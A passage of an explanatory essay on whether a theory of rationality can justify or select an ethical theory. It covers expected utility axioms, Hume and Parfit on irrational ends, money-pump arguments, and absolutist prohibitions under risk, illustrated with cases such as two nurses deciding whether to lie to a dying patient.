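# Can a theory of rationality justify or select an ethical theory, and what to do under moral uncertainty

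## What it would mean for rationality to settle ethics

A theory of rationality is an account of how a person should think and choose, given what she believes and wants. An ethical theory is a general account of which acts are right, or which outcomes are better than others, and why. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how the two relate. Some have hoped to show that anyone who reasons correctly must arrive at one particular ethical theory, much as anyone who adds correctly arrives at the same total. Others think that reasoning well is compatible with very different moralities, or with none. The dispute also matters in practice, because a person who cannot work out which ethical theory is right still has to act, and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing under this uncertainty.

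Suppose that Anna and Ruth are nurses on the same ward. A patient with a few hours to live asks them whether his son survived the car crash they were in. Both nurses know that the son died, and they agree on all the other relevant facts: the patient will believe whatever they tell him, he will not live to find out otherwise, silence would give the answer away, and the truth would make his last hours miserable. Anna is a utilitarian. *Rationality and Morality* (Fehige and Wessels 2021) defines utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if no other act the agent can perform brings about more welfare worldwide. So Anna thinks they should tell him that his son is fine. Ruth thinks that lying is always wrong, even when the lie is kind and nobody will discover it. The two nurses are equally good at logic, weighing evidence and planning.

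A theory of rationality could catch some mistakes. If Ruth also believed that white lies about haircuts are fine, she would be contradicting herself. If Anna intended to spare the patient and believed that she could do so only by lying, but did not intend to lie, her plan would be incoherent. But suppose that neither has made this kind of mistake. One might still make three different claims about rationality and their dispute.

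The strongest claim is that rationality *justifies* an ethical theory, meaning that the theory follows from the requirements of rationality without any moral premise. If that were true of utilitarianism, Ruth would have to accept it simply because she reasons, and so would a third nurse who had never cared about right and wrong. A weaker claim is that rationality *selects* an ethical theory, meaning that all its rivals are irrational. If it selected utilitarianism, Ruth would still be making a mistake, but the third nurse might not be, since showing that every rival fails does not show that one must accept the remaining theory. The weakest claim is that rationality only *constrains* the choice, ruling out some ethical theories but leaving several, which may include both Anna's and Ruth's.

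A related but different question is whether it is always rational to *do* what morality requires. Fehige and Wessels mainly discuss this question. In their example, morality appears to require an affluent person to give eighty percent of her income to an effective charity, while practical rationality appears to require her to spend the money on completing her beloved collection of abstract paintings. They conclude that rationality and morality cannot be fully reconciled, even for people whose beliefs are in good order. This is a problem about motivation and authority, because the collector may be sure which ethical theory is right and still ask why she should obey it. Anna and Ruth are both willing to do what morality requires, but they disagree about what that is.

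### Ends, means and two kinds of rationality

An end is something a person wants or values for its own sake. Instrumental rationality is choosing well given one's ends and beliefs, whatever those ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking. He is instrumentally rational if he stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers, and irrational if he does nothing.

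According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally irrational when she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly there need not be irrational, because she may plan to go by sea. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Immanuel Kant's account of these requirements, gives the example of a man who resolves to lose twenty pounds and concludes that he can do it only by giving up chocolate. He can satisfy the requirement by giving up either the chocolate or the resolution. Kant called such demands hypothetical imperatives because they bind a person only as long as she has the end, whereas a categorical imperative would bind her whatever her ends were.

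People can apply this kind of test without first agreeing about what is worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that he should not keep the two together. Similarly, Ruth can tell Anna that her plan is incoherent without conceding anything about lying. Instrumental rationality is also not the same as selfishness, though people often equate them. Whether someone is an egoist depends on what she desires, as Fehige and Wessels point out, and a person who strongly wants others to do well and acts on that desire is an altruist. Anna and Ruth both have moral ends.

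On a substantive conception of rationality, ends themselves can be irrational, because there can be reasons against them that hold regardless of what the person wants. A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and presses a button he knows will start one, is perfectly coherent. If he is irrational, the fault must lie in his end. Tenenbaum (2021), in *Rational Powers in Action I*, draws much the same line, distinguishing how a rational person chooses a conception of the good life, which is the subject of substantive practical rationality, from how efficiently she pursues it. Philosophers disagree about whether the substantive kind should be called "rationality". Some, such as John Broome, keep the word for coherence and would say only that a man who bets his life savings on a horse race has strong reason not to. The disagreement is partly verbal, since neither side denies that there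 can be strong reasons against the bet.

The choice of sense does matter for Anna and Ruth, though, because the substantive notion makes it easy for rationality to settle ethics. Ruth could assert that there is decisive reason never to lie, add that it is irrational to ignore a decisive reason, and conclude that Anna is irrational. But the first step assumes Ruth's ethics, so Anna will reject it. The three claims are only interesting if "rationality" means something that both nurses accept before they start arguing. The obvious candidate is instrumental rationality together with coherence among beliefs and preferences. Followers of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that reason serves the passions, hold that practical rationality consists only of this. Kantians think that the requirements of reason ultimately bind everyone to the moral law.

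### From preferences to numbers

So far the requirement has concerned one end at a time. But people have many competing ends and can't be certain what their acts will bring about. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes the usual response, which is to consider all of a person's ends together. Her desire for leisure may have to give way to a career that matters more to her, and the rational act is the one that best advances the whole set, given how likely she thinks each result is. Defining "best" requires knowing how much each outcome matters to her. Decision theorists derive this from her preferences, including her preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities.

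The standard theory puts four conditions on such preferences, the consistency axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. She never simply lacks a view.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with that probability and C otherwise.
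- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with A as one of its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place, whatever the other prize is.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences of this sort. If a person meets all four conditions, then one can assign a number to every outcome, its utility, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

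EU = p₁ × U(outcome 1) + p₂ × U(outcome 2) + …

The utility function, which assigns the numbers, is unique except for its zero and unit. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them gives new numbers that represent the same preferences.

An example shows where utilities come from. On her day off, Anna would rather go to a concert than hike, and rather hike than stay at home. We can choose two of the utilities freely, so let the concert have utility 1 and staying at home utility 0. Suppose she can either hike for certain or take a gamble between the concert and staying at home. She takes the gamble if it gives her a 90% chance of the concert, prefers the hike if the chance is 50%, and is indifferent if it is 70%. The utility of the hike is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

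We can use that number to work out what she should prefer in choices she hasn't faced yet. Suppose she can have either a coin toss between the hike and home, or a 40% chance of the concert and home otherwise. The hike is worth as much to her as a 70% chance of the concert, so the coin toss is worth as much as a 35% chance of the concert (half of 70%), and she should prefer the 40% chance. If she picks the coin toss, her preferences violate at least one of the axioms.

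Multiplying all the utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives 20 for home, 90 for the hike and 120 for the concert. The ratio between differences stays the same, since on both scales the step from home to the hike is 70% of the step from home to the concert. The ratio between the utilities themselves changes, so the new numbers don't show that the concert is six times as good for Anna as staying at home, which had the value zero on the first scale. A scale of this kind is called an interval scale. Temperature is an everyday example. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale gives only the order (concert, hike, home), so any other numbers in the same order would do as well.

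Ethical theories differ in the same respect. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe an ethical theory by the choice-worthiness it assigns to each option, which is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. Ruth's theory might be merely ordinal. She may rank telling the patient gently above telling him bluntly, and both above lying, without any view about how much worse the lie is. Anna's theory seems to contain more information, since differences between amounts of welfare can be larger or smaller. But even if both theories had interval scales, the zero and unit of each would be arbitrary, and the theorem doesn't determine how Anna's numbers compare with Ruth's.

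"Utility" in the theorem does not mean welfare or pleasure, and a person with no interest in anyone's welfare can have a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that expected utility theory allows a utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total welfare to use any utility function that increases with total welfare. Twice the welfare need not mean twice the utility, so she may be cautious about gambles with welfare. Even for Anna, then, getting from the axioms to the rule that one should maximise expected welfare requires a further argument.

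There are also doubts about whether the axioms are requirements of rationality. Some theorists read a person's preferences off her behaviour alone, but then, as Wallace and Kiesewetter note, one can interpret virtually anything she does as maximising utility. To serve as a standard, the axioms have to be conditions that real people sometimes violate. But some people who appear to violate them seem sensible, such as those who settle for a good enough outcome when they could get a better one, or who care more about avoiding disasters than expected utility theory allows. These doubts also apply to any argument from the axioms to an ethical conclusion.

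### Doubt about facts and doubt about ethics

Expected utility theory is a tool for handling factual uncertainty. In a standard case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose death has a utility of −100, a complete cure +100 and a partial cure +90. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, whereas A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, although she knows that either B or C would be better. Her uncertainty is only about the drugs' effects, since she has no doubt that what matters is the patient's health.

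In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice has £20, which would buy her a pleasant meal out or four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, she may still not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which ethical theory or moral claim is right.

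Credences can describe both kinds of doubt. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Jill has credence 0.5 that drug B is the cure. Alice might have credence 0.6 that she ought to donate and 0.4 that she may keep the money. Few people could put such exact figures on their moral beliefs, but MacAskill and colleagues say that their account does not depend on the exact values.

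Anna and Ruth have each met someone equally well informed and careful who disagrees with her, and MacAskill and colleagues take that as a reason for each to lower her confidence. They also appeal to psychological research on overconfidence, in which people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Extending this finding to ethics is a leap, because researchers can check answers to factual questions but have no comparable way to check moral ones. As an indirect check, MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at people who change their minds. Someone who is 99% confident of utilitarianism and an egalitarian a year later was probably too confident the first time. This seems right, but it doesn't establish exactly how uncertain anyone should be.

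If rationality only narrows the range of acceptable ethical theories, Ruth could reason flawlessly all her life and still divide her credence between her own view and Anna's. But she could easily be in doubt even if rationality justified one of the two. A mathematician can be unsure of a theorem that follows from axioms she accepts, because the proof is long and she may have made a mistake, and proofs in ethics (if there are any) are likely to be harder to check. Either way, Ruth has to answer her patient. She might act on the theory she finds most likely, or she might somehow weigh what is at stake on each theory by her credence in it, and these approaches can lead her to give him different answers.

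## Why a theory of means does not supply ends

Suppose Ruth wants to convince Anna that they must not lie to the patient, without assuming anything about morality that Anna rejects. Both nurses accept that a person should take the means to her ends and keep her preferences consistent, so Ruth might try to argue from these principles. A short argument that goes back to Hume implies that she will fail, and that Anna would also fail if she tried to derive utilitarianism the same way.

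1. Instrumental rationality judges a person's choices only relative to her ends and beliefs.
2. A person can adopt any of the rival ethical theories as an end, by aiming at whatever the theory counts as right or good.
3. She can pursue each of them with perfect consistency.
4. So the fact that someone is instrumentally rational does not favour one ethical theory over another.

The claim about what instrumental rationality judges is nearly a definition. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* treats the question of what would achieve an end as theoretical, meaning that it is about what is the case. Kant, who thought that reason does much more than answer such questions, compared a doctor's instructions for curing a man with a poisoner's instructions for killing him. If both reliably produce the intended result, they are equally good as instructions.

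Adopting a theory as an end takes more than believing it. A student might find the arguments for utilitarianism convincing and still spend all her money on herself. But she could choose to make total welfare her aim, and Ruth can make it her aim never to lie. It is a separate question whether a utility function can represent every ethical theory.

### Three people with the same options

Anna wants as much welfare in the world as possible. Edgar, an egoist, cares only about his own welfare, and Malcolm cares only about making other people worse off. Each of the three wins £2,000 and has a neighbour with a painful hip. They can spend the money on a holiday, pay for the neighbour's operation, or pay someone to wreck the neighbour's garden, for which the police will fine them. The table gives the change in welfare from each option and the utility each person assigns to it.

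| Option | Own welfare | Neighbour's welfare | Edgar's utility | Anna's utility | Malcolm's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Operation | 0 | +30 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Vandalism | −10 | −10 | −10 | −20 | 10 |

Edgar's utilities equal his own welfare, Anna's equal the sum of her own welfare and the neighbour's, and Malcolm's equal the neighbour's welfare with the sign reversed. So Edgar goes on holiday, Anna pays for the operation, and Malcolm hires the vandal, although he has to pay a fine.

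If all three rank gambles by expected utility, they all satisfy the four consistency axioms. Each person assigns every gamble a number, so they can compare any two gambles, and their preferences never run in a circle. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst options be exactly as good as the middle one. For Edgar, the operation is as good as a 50% chance of the holiday and otherwise vandalism. For Anna, the holiday is as good as a 60% chance of the operation and otherwise vandalism, since 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10. For Malcolm, the holiday is as good as a 75% chance of vandalism and otherwise the operation, since 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−30) = 0. Independence also holds. For example, Malcolm prefers vandalism to the holiday, so he should prefer a coin toss between vandalism and the operation to one between the holiday and the operation. He does, because their expected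 utilities are −10 and −15.

A person can assign any utilities to a set of outcomes and still satisfy the axioms, as long as she ranks gambles by their average utility. Imagine someone who wants total welfare to be as low as possible. His utilities are Anna's multiplied by −1. He prefers one gamble to another exactly when Anna has the opposite preference, and he is indifferent whenever she is. If her preferences contain no gaps or cycles, then neither do his, since reversing a cycle gives another cycle. The axioms therefore give no basis for choosing utilitarianism even over its exact opposite.

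One can still criticise Malcolm's planning. If he hired a vandal he knew to be unreliable when a better one charged the same, he would be choosing badly by his own standards. But acting on this criticism would only make him better at cruelty.

### Hume on reason and passion

The best-known statement of the view that reason can't assess ends is in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), book 2, part 3, section 3. Hume wrote that he would not be going against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Nor would he be if he accepted total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, or chose something he admitted was less good for him over something better.

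Hume argued that reason discovers what is true or false, and that something can be true or false only if it represents the world as being a certain way. Beliefs do this, but passions, which for Hume include any desire, do not. Being angry no more represents the world than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. So a passion can't conflict with reason directly. It can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that won't achieve their end because they are mistaken about causes and effects. Even then, Hume added, strictly speaking only the judgement is unreasonable.

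Many philosophers have taken this passage as the source of the instrumental view, on which reason requires only that people take the means to their ends. But a smoker who has resolved to quit may know that he must refuse the next cigarette and smoke it anyway. He makes no mistake about causes and effects, so if only false judgements are contrary to reason, his act isn't, and Hume was not an instrumentalist. Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram read Hume this way, as a sceptic who rejected even the norm of taking the means. Hampton thought the resulting view defied common sense. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, accepts the sceptical reading and defends the view, though he notes that Hume never explicitly says that ignoring the means is compatible with reason. Even Hubin (2001), who defends instrumentalism in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, remarks that by the usual definition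 Hume seems not to be a Humean.

The sceptical reading fits the text better, because the only failure over means that Hume describes involves a false belief. But it would not help Ruth, because if reason assesses only beliefs, it provides no more grounds for criticising Malcolm than it did on the instrumental reading. Challenging Hume's starting point, that reason is concerned only with truth and falsity, could help her. Parfit (1984) did this in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire may be irrational because it gives one no reason to act.

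### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit supported this with an imaginary man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when planning ahead, he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a conventional division of the calendar. Parfit judged him irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

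If Parfit's verdict is right, rationality includes more than instrumental rationality. Choices would still be instrumentally rational only relative to ends, but the ends themselves would be open to rational criticism. Defenders of Hume have therefore examined closely whether the man Parfit describes would really be irrational.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* defends the man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Richard Chappell describes her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguished two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. In the other, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even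 while he feels it. This man, whom Chappell calls Indy, regards the pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Since he stays calm and in a sense doesn't suffer, his choice of the Tuesday operation looks much less mad.

Chappell objects that Indy is responding to a difference in the experience, not to the day. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. To remove this difference, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. The man can choose either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday, during which the machine convinces him that it is Wednesday so that he feels no detachment. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

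This is a good answer to the version with Indy, but its last step relies on the intuition that nobody could rationally choose the intense suffering, and it doesn't reveal an inconsistency. A man who assigns zero utility to any pain on a Tuesday, whatever day he believes it is, can rank every gamble by expected utility and satisfy all four axioms, just as Malcolm does. The disagreement is about whether someone can be fully coherent and still irrational. Parfit later used the badness of future agony to argue more generally that reasons can't depend only on what people desire. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, grants that everyone has reason now to avoid future agony, which leaves open whether a theory based on desires can explain that reason.

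Parfit's kind of criticism might also be less useful in ethics than one would expect. He applied it to a man who cares a lot about people living within a mile of his home and little about people just beyond it. Parfit called this irrational too, since the mile is an arbitrary line. But he thought it was not irrational to care equally about everyone, or to care more about one's own community. He thought someone with no concern for others was deplorable but perhaps not irrational. So the objection to arbitrary lines does not show that either Anna or Edgar is irrational. Parfit left open the stronger claim that rationality requires everyone to care about morality and other people's needs, but Edgar would reject that claim, and the case of the Tuesdays gives him no reason to accept it. Even for attitudes to time, Podgorski (2025) finds in *Rationality and Time Bias* that it is surprisingly hard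 to justify the common-sense view that some are rational and others are not.

### Whether the instrumental principle can stand alone

A deeper objection concerns why Malcolm, or anyone, should take the means to his ends. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, argues that there can be no requirement to take the means to one's ends unless there are also ends one is required to have. If she is right, anyone who accepts the instrumental principle must also accept that some ends are required.

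Part of Korsgaard's case is a dilemma for Hume's followers. If a person's actions reveal her ends, she can't fail to pursue them, and a principle that no one could violate can't guide anyone. To make failure possible, Hume's followers have to separate her ends from what she actually pursues. They could say that her ends are what she has reason to want, but then reason assesses ends after all. Or they could say that her ends are what she really wants, as opposed to what tempts her at the moment. Korsgaard replies that this requires a further, non-instrumental principle that people ought to do what they really want.

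Warren Quinn raised a similar worry by imagining a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though not because he wants to hear music or news. It is hard to see why this disposition gives him any reason to turn on a radio, and if a bare urge gives no reason to pursue an end, it gives none to take the means. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, also holds that we are not genuinely required to take the means to ends we merely happen to desire. Pendlebury, in *The Kantian's Desire*, defends a related Kantian view, on which desires arise outside reason but matter in deliberation because reason gives them weight.

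Hubin answers the charge that the instrumental principle is impossible to violate with the example of Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps saying things that start quarrels, although she isn't trying to start them, so her actions already conflict with what she wants. If she instead restrains herself and pursues harmony, believing that this will improve the relationship when only standing up to her mother would, then her own ends give her reason not to pursue harmony. If the relationship is hopeless, and caring about it makes her waste effort that her other ends need, she even has instrumental reason to try to stop caring about it, although it is one of her ultimate ends. An instrumentalist can't criticise an ultimate end in itself, but Hubin thinks that demanding this simply assumes that instrumentalism is false. The man with the radios has a disposition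 to do something, but that doesn't mean he values doing it, just as people can be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing that.

But Korsgaard can still ask where the reasons come from. Hubin replies that ends can generate reasons for the means without having reasons behind them. He compares ends to the most basic rule of a legal system, as H. L. A. Hart described it. A statute is valid because it meets the criteria in this rule. The rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, because it is the standard of validity, and judges and officials simply accept it. Similarly, Hubin says, for an act to be rationally advisable is just for it to be suitably related to the agent's ends, which are brute facts about her psychology. He calls this "groundless normativity".

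Hubin accepts that this makes instrumental rationality less impressive. Calling an act rationally advisable for someone means that it best promotes her ends, and doesn't amount to recommending it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act *against* the reasons they have in this sense. This position is coherent and lets one call Malcolm rational without approving of anything he does. Korsgaard wants a stronger notion, on which a rational requirement has a real claim on the person it applies to. The comparison with law doesn't show that brute ends can supply such a claim.

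Whether Hubin or Korsgaard is right, the instrumental principle alone doesn't supply Ruth with a required end. On Hubin's view, the principle works without any required ends. On Korsgaard's, it presupposes them, but a further argument has to establish what they are. Korsgaard offers such an argument, from the nature of agency, and if it succeeds, rationality as a whole may settle a good deal of ethics.

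Finlay resists the Kantians more radically, by rejecting the norm that people must take the means to their ends. The Kantians' strongest argument is that this norm applies to a person whatever she desires, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. Anyone who accepts it, they argue, has accepted one command of pure reason and has no principled ground for ruling out others, including moral ones. Finlay denies that there is such a command. A genuine one would have to be possible to violate, yet so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He revises the norm step by step until it is reasonable enough. It has to let people drop an end, as the man who wanted to lose weight could drop his resolution, and it can't apply to everything a person values. Someone who values world peace, and believes that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve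 it, doesn't have to choose between killing and no longer valuing peace. This leaves the familiar requirement to intend the necessary means or stop intending the end.

Finlay then argues that nobody can violate this, because intending an end includes intending whatever one believes is necessary to achieve it. On his account, a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and later knowingly lights a cigarette has abandoned the resolution, even if he still wishes he could quit. This is plausible for some smokers but seems too strong in general. A student may intend to hand in an essay on Friday, know on Thursday night that she has to start immediately, and watch television without having decided to miss the deadline. Finlay would have to say that she has given up her intention or put what she knows out of her mind. Her behaviour is also consistent with the ordinary view that she still intends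 to hand the essay in and is being irrational.

In Finlay's own account, "ought" is always relative to some end. Malcolm ought to hire the reliable vandal given the end of harming his neighbour, but he ought to leave the garden alone given other ends. If Finlay is right, instrumental rationality provides even less basis for deriving an ethical theory.

### What the argument leaves open

One ethical theory could still be better than another even if instrumental rationality can't choose between them. Two people can each have consistent beliefs about when the dinosaurs died out, one putting it at 66 million years ago and the other at 6,000. Logic alone can't settle who is right, but the evidence from rocks and fossils does. Similarly, instrumental rationality may fail to separate Anna from Malcolm because it takes their ends as given, while something else, such as the badness of suffering, counts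 heavily against Malcolm. The conclusion that no ethical theory is better than any other requires the extra premise that only instrumental rationality could make one better, and the four steps don't support that premise.

They also don't establish relativism, the view that what is right depends on the standards of a person or society, or nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong. A nihilist can accept the argument, but so can someone who thinks that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone wants. She can say that Malcolm acts terribly even though he plans well, but she can't tell him that pursuing his own aims consistently would commit him to leaving the garden alone.

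The most doubtful step is the claim that a person can pursue *every* ethical theory with perfect consistency. Edgar, Anna and Malcolm can easily be consistent because each cares about a single quantity and ranks gambles by its average. That might not be possible for someone whose ethical theory treats some options as incomparable, or forbids trading one value for any amount of another.

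## Which ethical theories consistency rules out

Even if instrumental rationality can't single out one ethical theory, it might rule some out. Many moral views have a more complicated structure than Edgar's, Anna's or Malcolm's, and each consistency axiom seems to conflict with a different kind of view. Whether such a conflict refutes the view depends on why a rational person has to obey the axiom and, less obviously, on how one describes the options.

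### Preferences that run in a circle

Views that compare different pairs of options in different ways can violate transitivity. Nadia, who runs a pain clinic, must choose which group of patients to treat. If two groups are in similar pain, she treats the larger one. If one group is in much worse pain, she treats that one however small it is, because she thinks mild complaints never add up to a severe one. On a scale from 0 to 10, group A is one patient with pain at level 9, group B is five patients at level 7, and group C is 25 patients at level 5. Nadia counts pain levels two points apart as similar, so she would rather treat B than A, and C than B. Transitivity then requires her to prefer treating C to treating A. But she counts pain four points higher as much worse, so she would rather treat A than C.

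The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the consistency axioms, begins with an example from the 1950s. A dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the more prestigious job when the salaries differ by $500, but the better-paid one when they differ by $1,000. He holds the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

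A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape by looking ahead and stopping after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers and has the dean announce them all in advance. The candidate can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and be left alone. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship in exchange, and if he refuses that too, the assistant professorship. Working backwards, the candidate sees that he would accept the last offer, since he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore leave him with the assistant professorship, which he likes less, so he would accept the associate professorship. At the start, then, he must either pay $20 to stay a full professor or end up as an associate professor. If he prefers the full professorship by more than $20, he pays, although he could have kept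 it for free by refusing every offer.

The main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because a person's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to face.

If Nadia lost only money, she could fairly reply that being easy to exploit is not a moral fault, since generous people are easy to exploit too and nobody concludes that generosity is a mistake. But what she gives up in a money pump can be anything she cares about. Suppose the clinic is about to treat group C and can also cure one more patient's headache. An administrator offers to leave the plan alone if Nadia gives up the headache treatment. Otherwise he will offer her a switch to B, and then, if she refuses, a switch to A. By the candidate's reasoning, she leaves the headache untreated.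 By her own moral standards, this is worse than treating both the headache and group C, which she could have done.

She could try to avoid this by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson objects that she will prefer to accept the last offer when it comes, and that merely having made a plan gives her no reason to stick to it. If she says she now cares about sticking to plans for its own sake, he calls that preference irrational. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of consistency, since it restricts what a person may care about.

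### Values that cannot be compared

A completeness requirement would rule out theories on which some goods are incomparable. A trustee may think that restoring a fresco and protecting a wetland are neither better than one another nor equally good, since an extra £1,000 for one of them wouldn't make it the better option. Suppose she has the money for the fresco and can exchange it for a choice between the wetland and the fresco with £1,000 less. She ranks neither of these above the other, so she may make the exchange and then choose the fresco, losing £1,000 for nothing.

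But her preferences don't force her to do this, because she could just as well choose the wetland. Gustafsson notes that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, and he adds a requirement of precaution, which says that she shouldn't give up the fresco for a choice that includes a worse version of it and nothing she prefers to it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow their plans whenever they don't prefer to abandon them, but he answers that abandoning such a plan isn't irrational. That may be right, but the trustee can still follow her plan as a policy without acting against her preferences. She is in a better position than Nadia, who would have to refuse an offer she wants to accept.

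### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Ruth thinks that lying is wrong whatever good it would do. Views of this kind are called absolutist, and they may violate the continuity axiom. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Someone with a rifle can save them only by shooting him. Shooting him is defence if he means to kill them, but otherwise he is innocent, and an absolutist may hold that one must never intentionally kill an innocent person. The person with the rifle can't be sure whether the skier means to kill them.

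In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers an absolutist could give. She could forbid the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. But nearly every act has some chance of breaking a moral rule. Any act might break a forgotten promise, for example, so an absolute rule about promises would forbid everything. She could instead forbid the shot only if the skier is certainly innocent, but then her rule would almost never apply. Or she could forbid it when the probability that the skier is innocent is above some threshold.

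Suppose she forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. Two skiers on different slopes are each about to kill ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. She may shoot either one, but shooting both carries a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, because the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%. If the threshold applies to the pair, she must not shoot both, even though shooting one doesn't weaken the case for shooting the other.

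The same thing happens in courts. If judges convict only when they are 99% sure of guilt, we should expect about ten innocent people in prison after a thousand independent convictions, and the chance that there are none is below 0.01%. Huemer argues that an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent therefore threatens to forbid any workable system of criminal justice.

An absolutist could apply the threshold to each act separately and deny that the pair needs its own verdict. But then pulling a single lever that fired both rifles would be forbidden, while pulling two levers in turn, one for each rifle, would be permissible. If she instead counted all the risks she takes in her life together, a surgeon would have to retire after a certain number of operations, however safe the next one was. Some absolutists forbid only intended harm to the innocent, hoping that people can be sure of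 their own intentions. Huemer replies that one may still have to decide whether to harm someone deliberately without knowing whether that person is innocent, as in the skier case.

An absolutist who accepts no risk of killing an innocent person violates continuity. She prefers stopping a guilty skier to doing nothing, and doing nothing to killing an innocent one, but no gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes is as good to her as doing nothing. An absolutist with a risk threshold violates independence. She prefers a shot with a 4% risk of killing an innocent person to doing nothing. But if each option has only a 98% chance of happening, and there is a 2% chance that she kills an innocent person instead, the total risk is 2% for doing nothing and 2% + 0.98 × 4% = 5.92% for the shot. The shot now exceeds her threshold, so her preference reverses.

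Gustafsson offers only what he calls *almost* a money-pump argument that violating continuity is irrational. An absolutist who accepts no risk of killing will pay £20 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, so an exploiter can collect £20 for practically nothing. He concedes that the principle that this is irrational may be less plausible than the principle that it is irrational to pay for what is free. The absolutist does get something for her money, because she removes a risk that matters more to her than any sum. The stronger objection to her view is that it forbids so much, which is as much a moral objection as one about consistency.

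### Representing prohibitions with utilities

*Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (Colyvan, Cox and Steele 2010) argues that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, which hold that more matters than how good the results are. One way to do this is to count the act as part of its outcome. "Ten people survive" then becomes two outcomes, one in which the rescuer killed an innocent man and one in which she didn't.

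Suppose that saving the ten people has a utility of +10 for her and killing an innocent person has a utility of −200. Shooting a skier who has a 4% chance of being innocent has an expected utility of 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2, so she should shoot. At 6% it would be −2, so she should not. She behaves as if she had a threshold of 5%, but the second skier causes no difficulty, because the benefits add up along with the risks and shooting both has an expected utility of 4.

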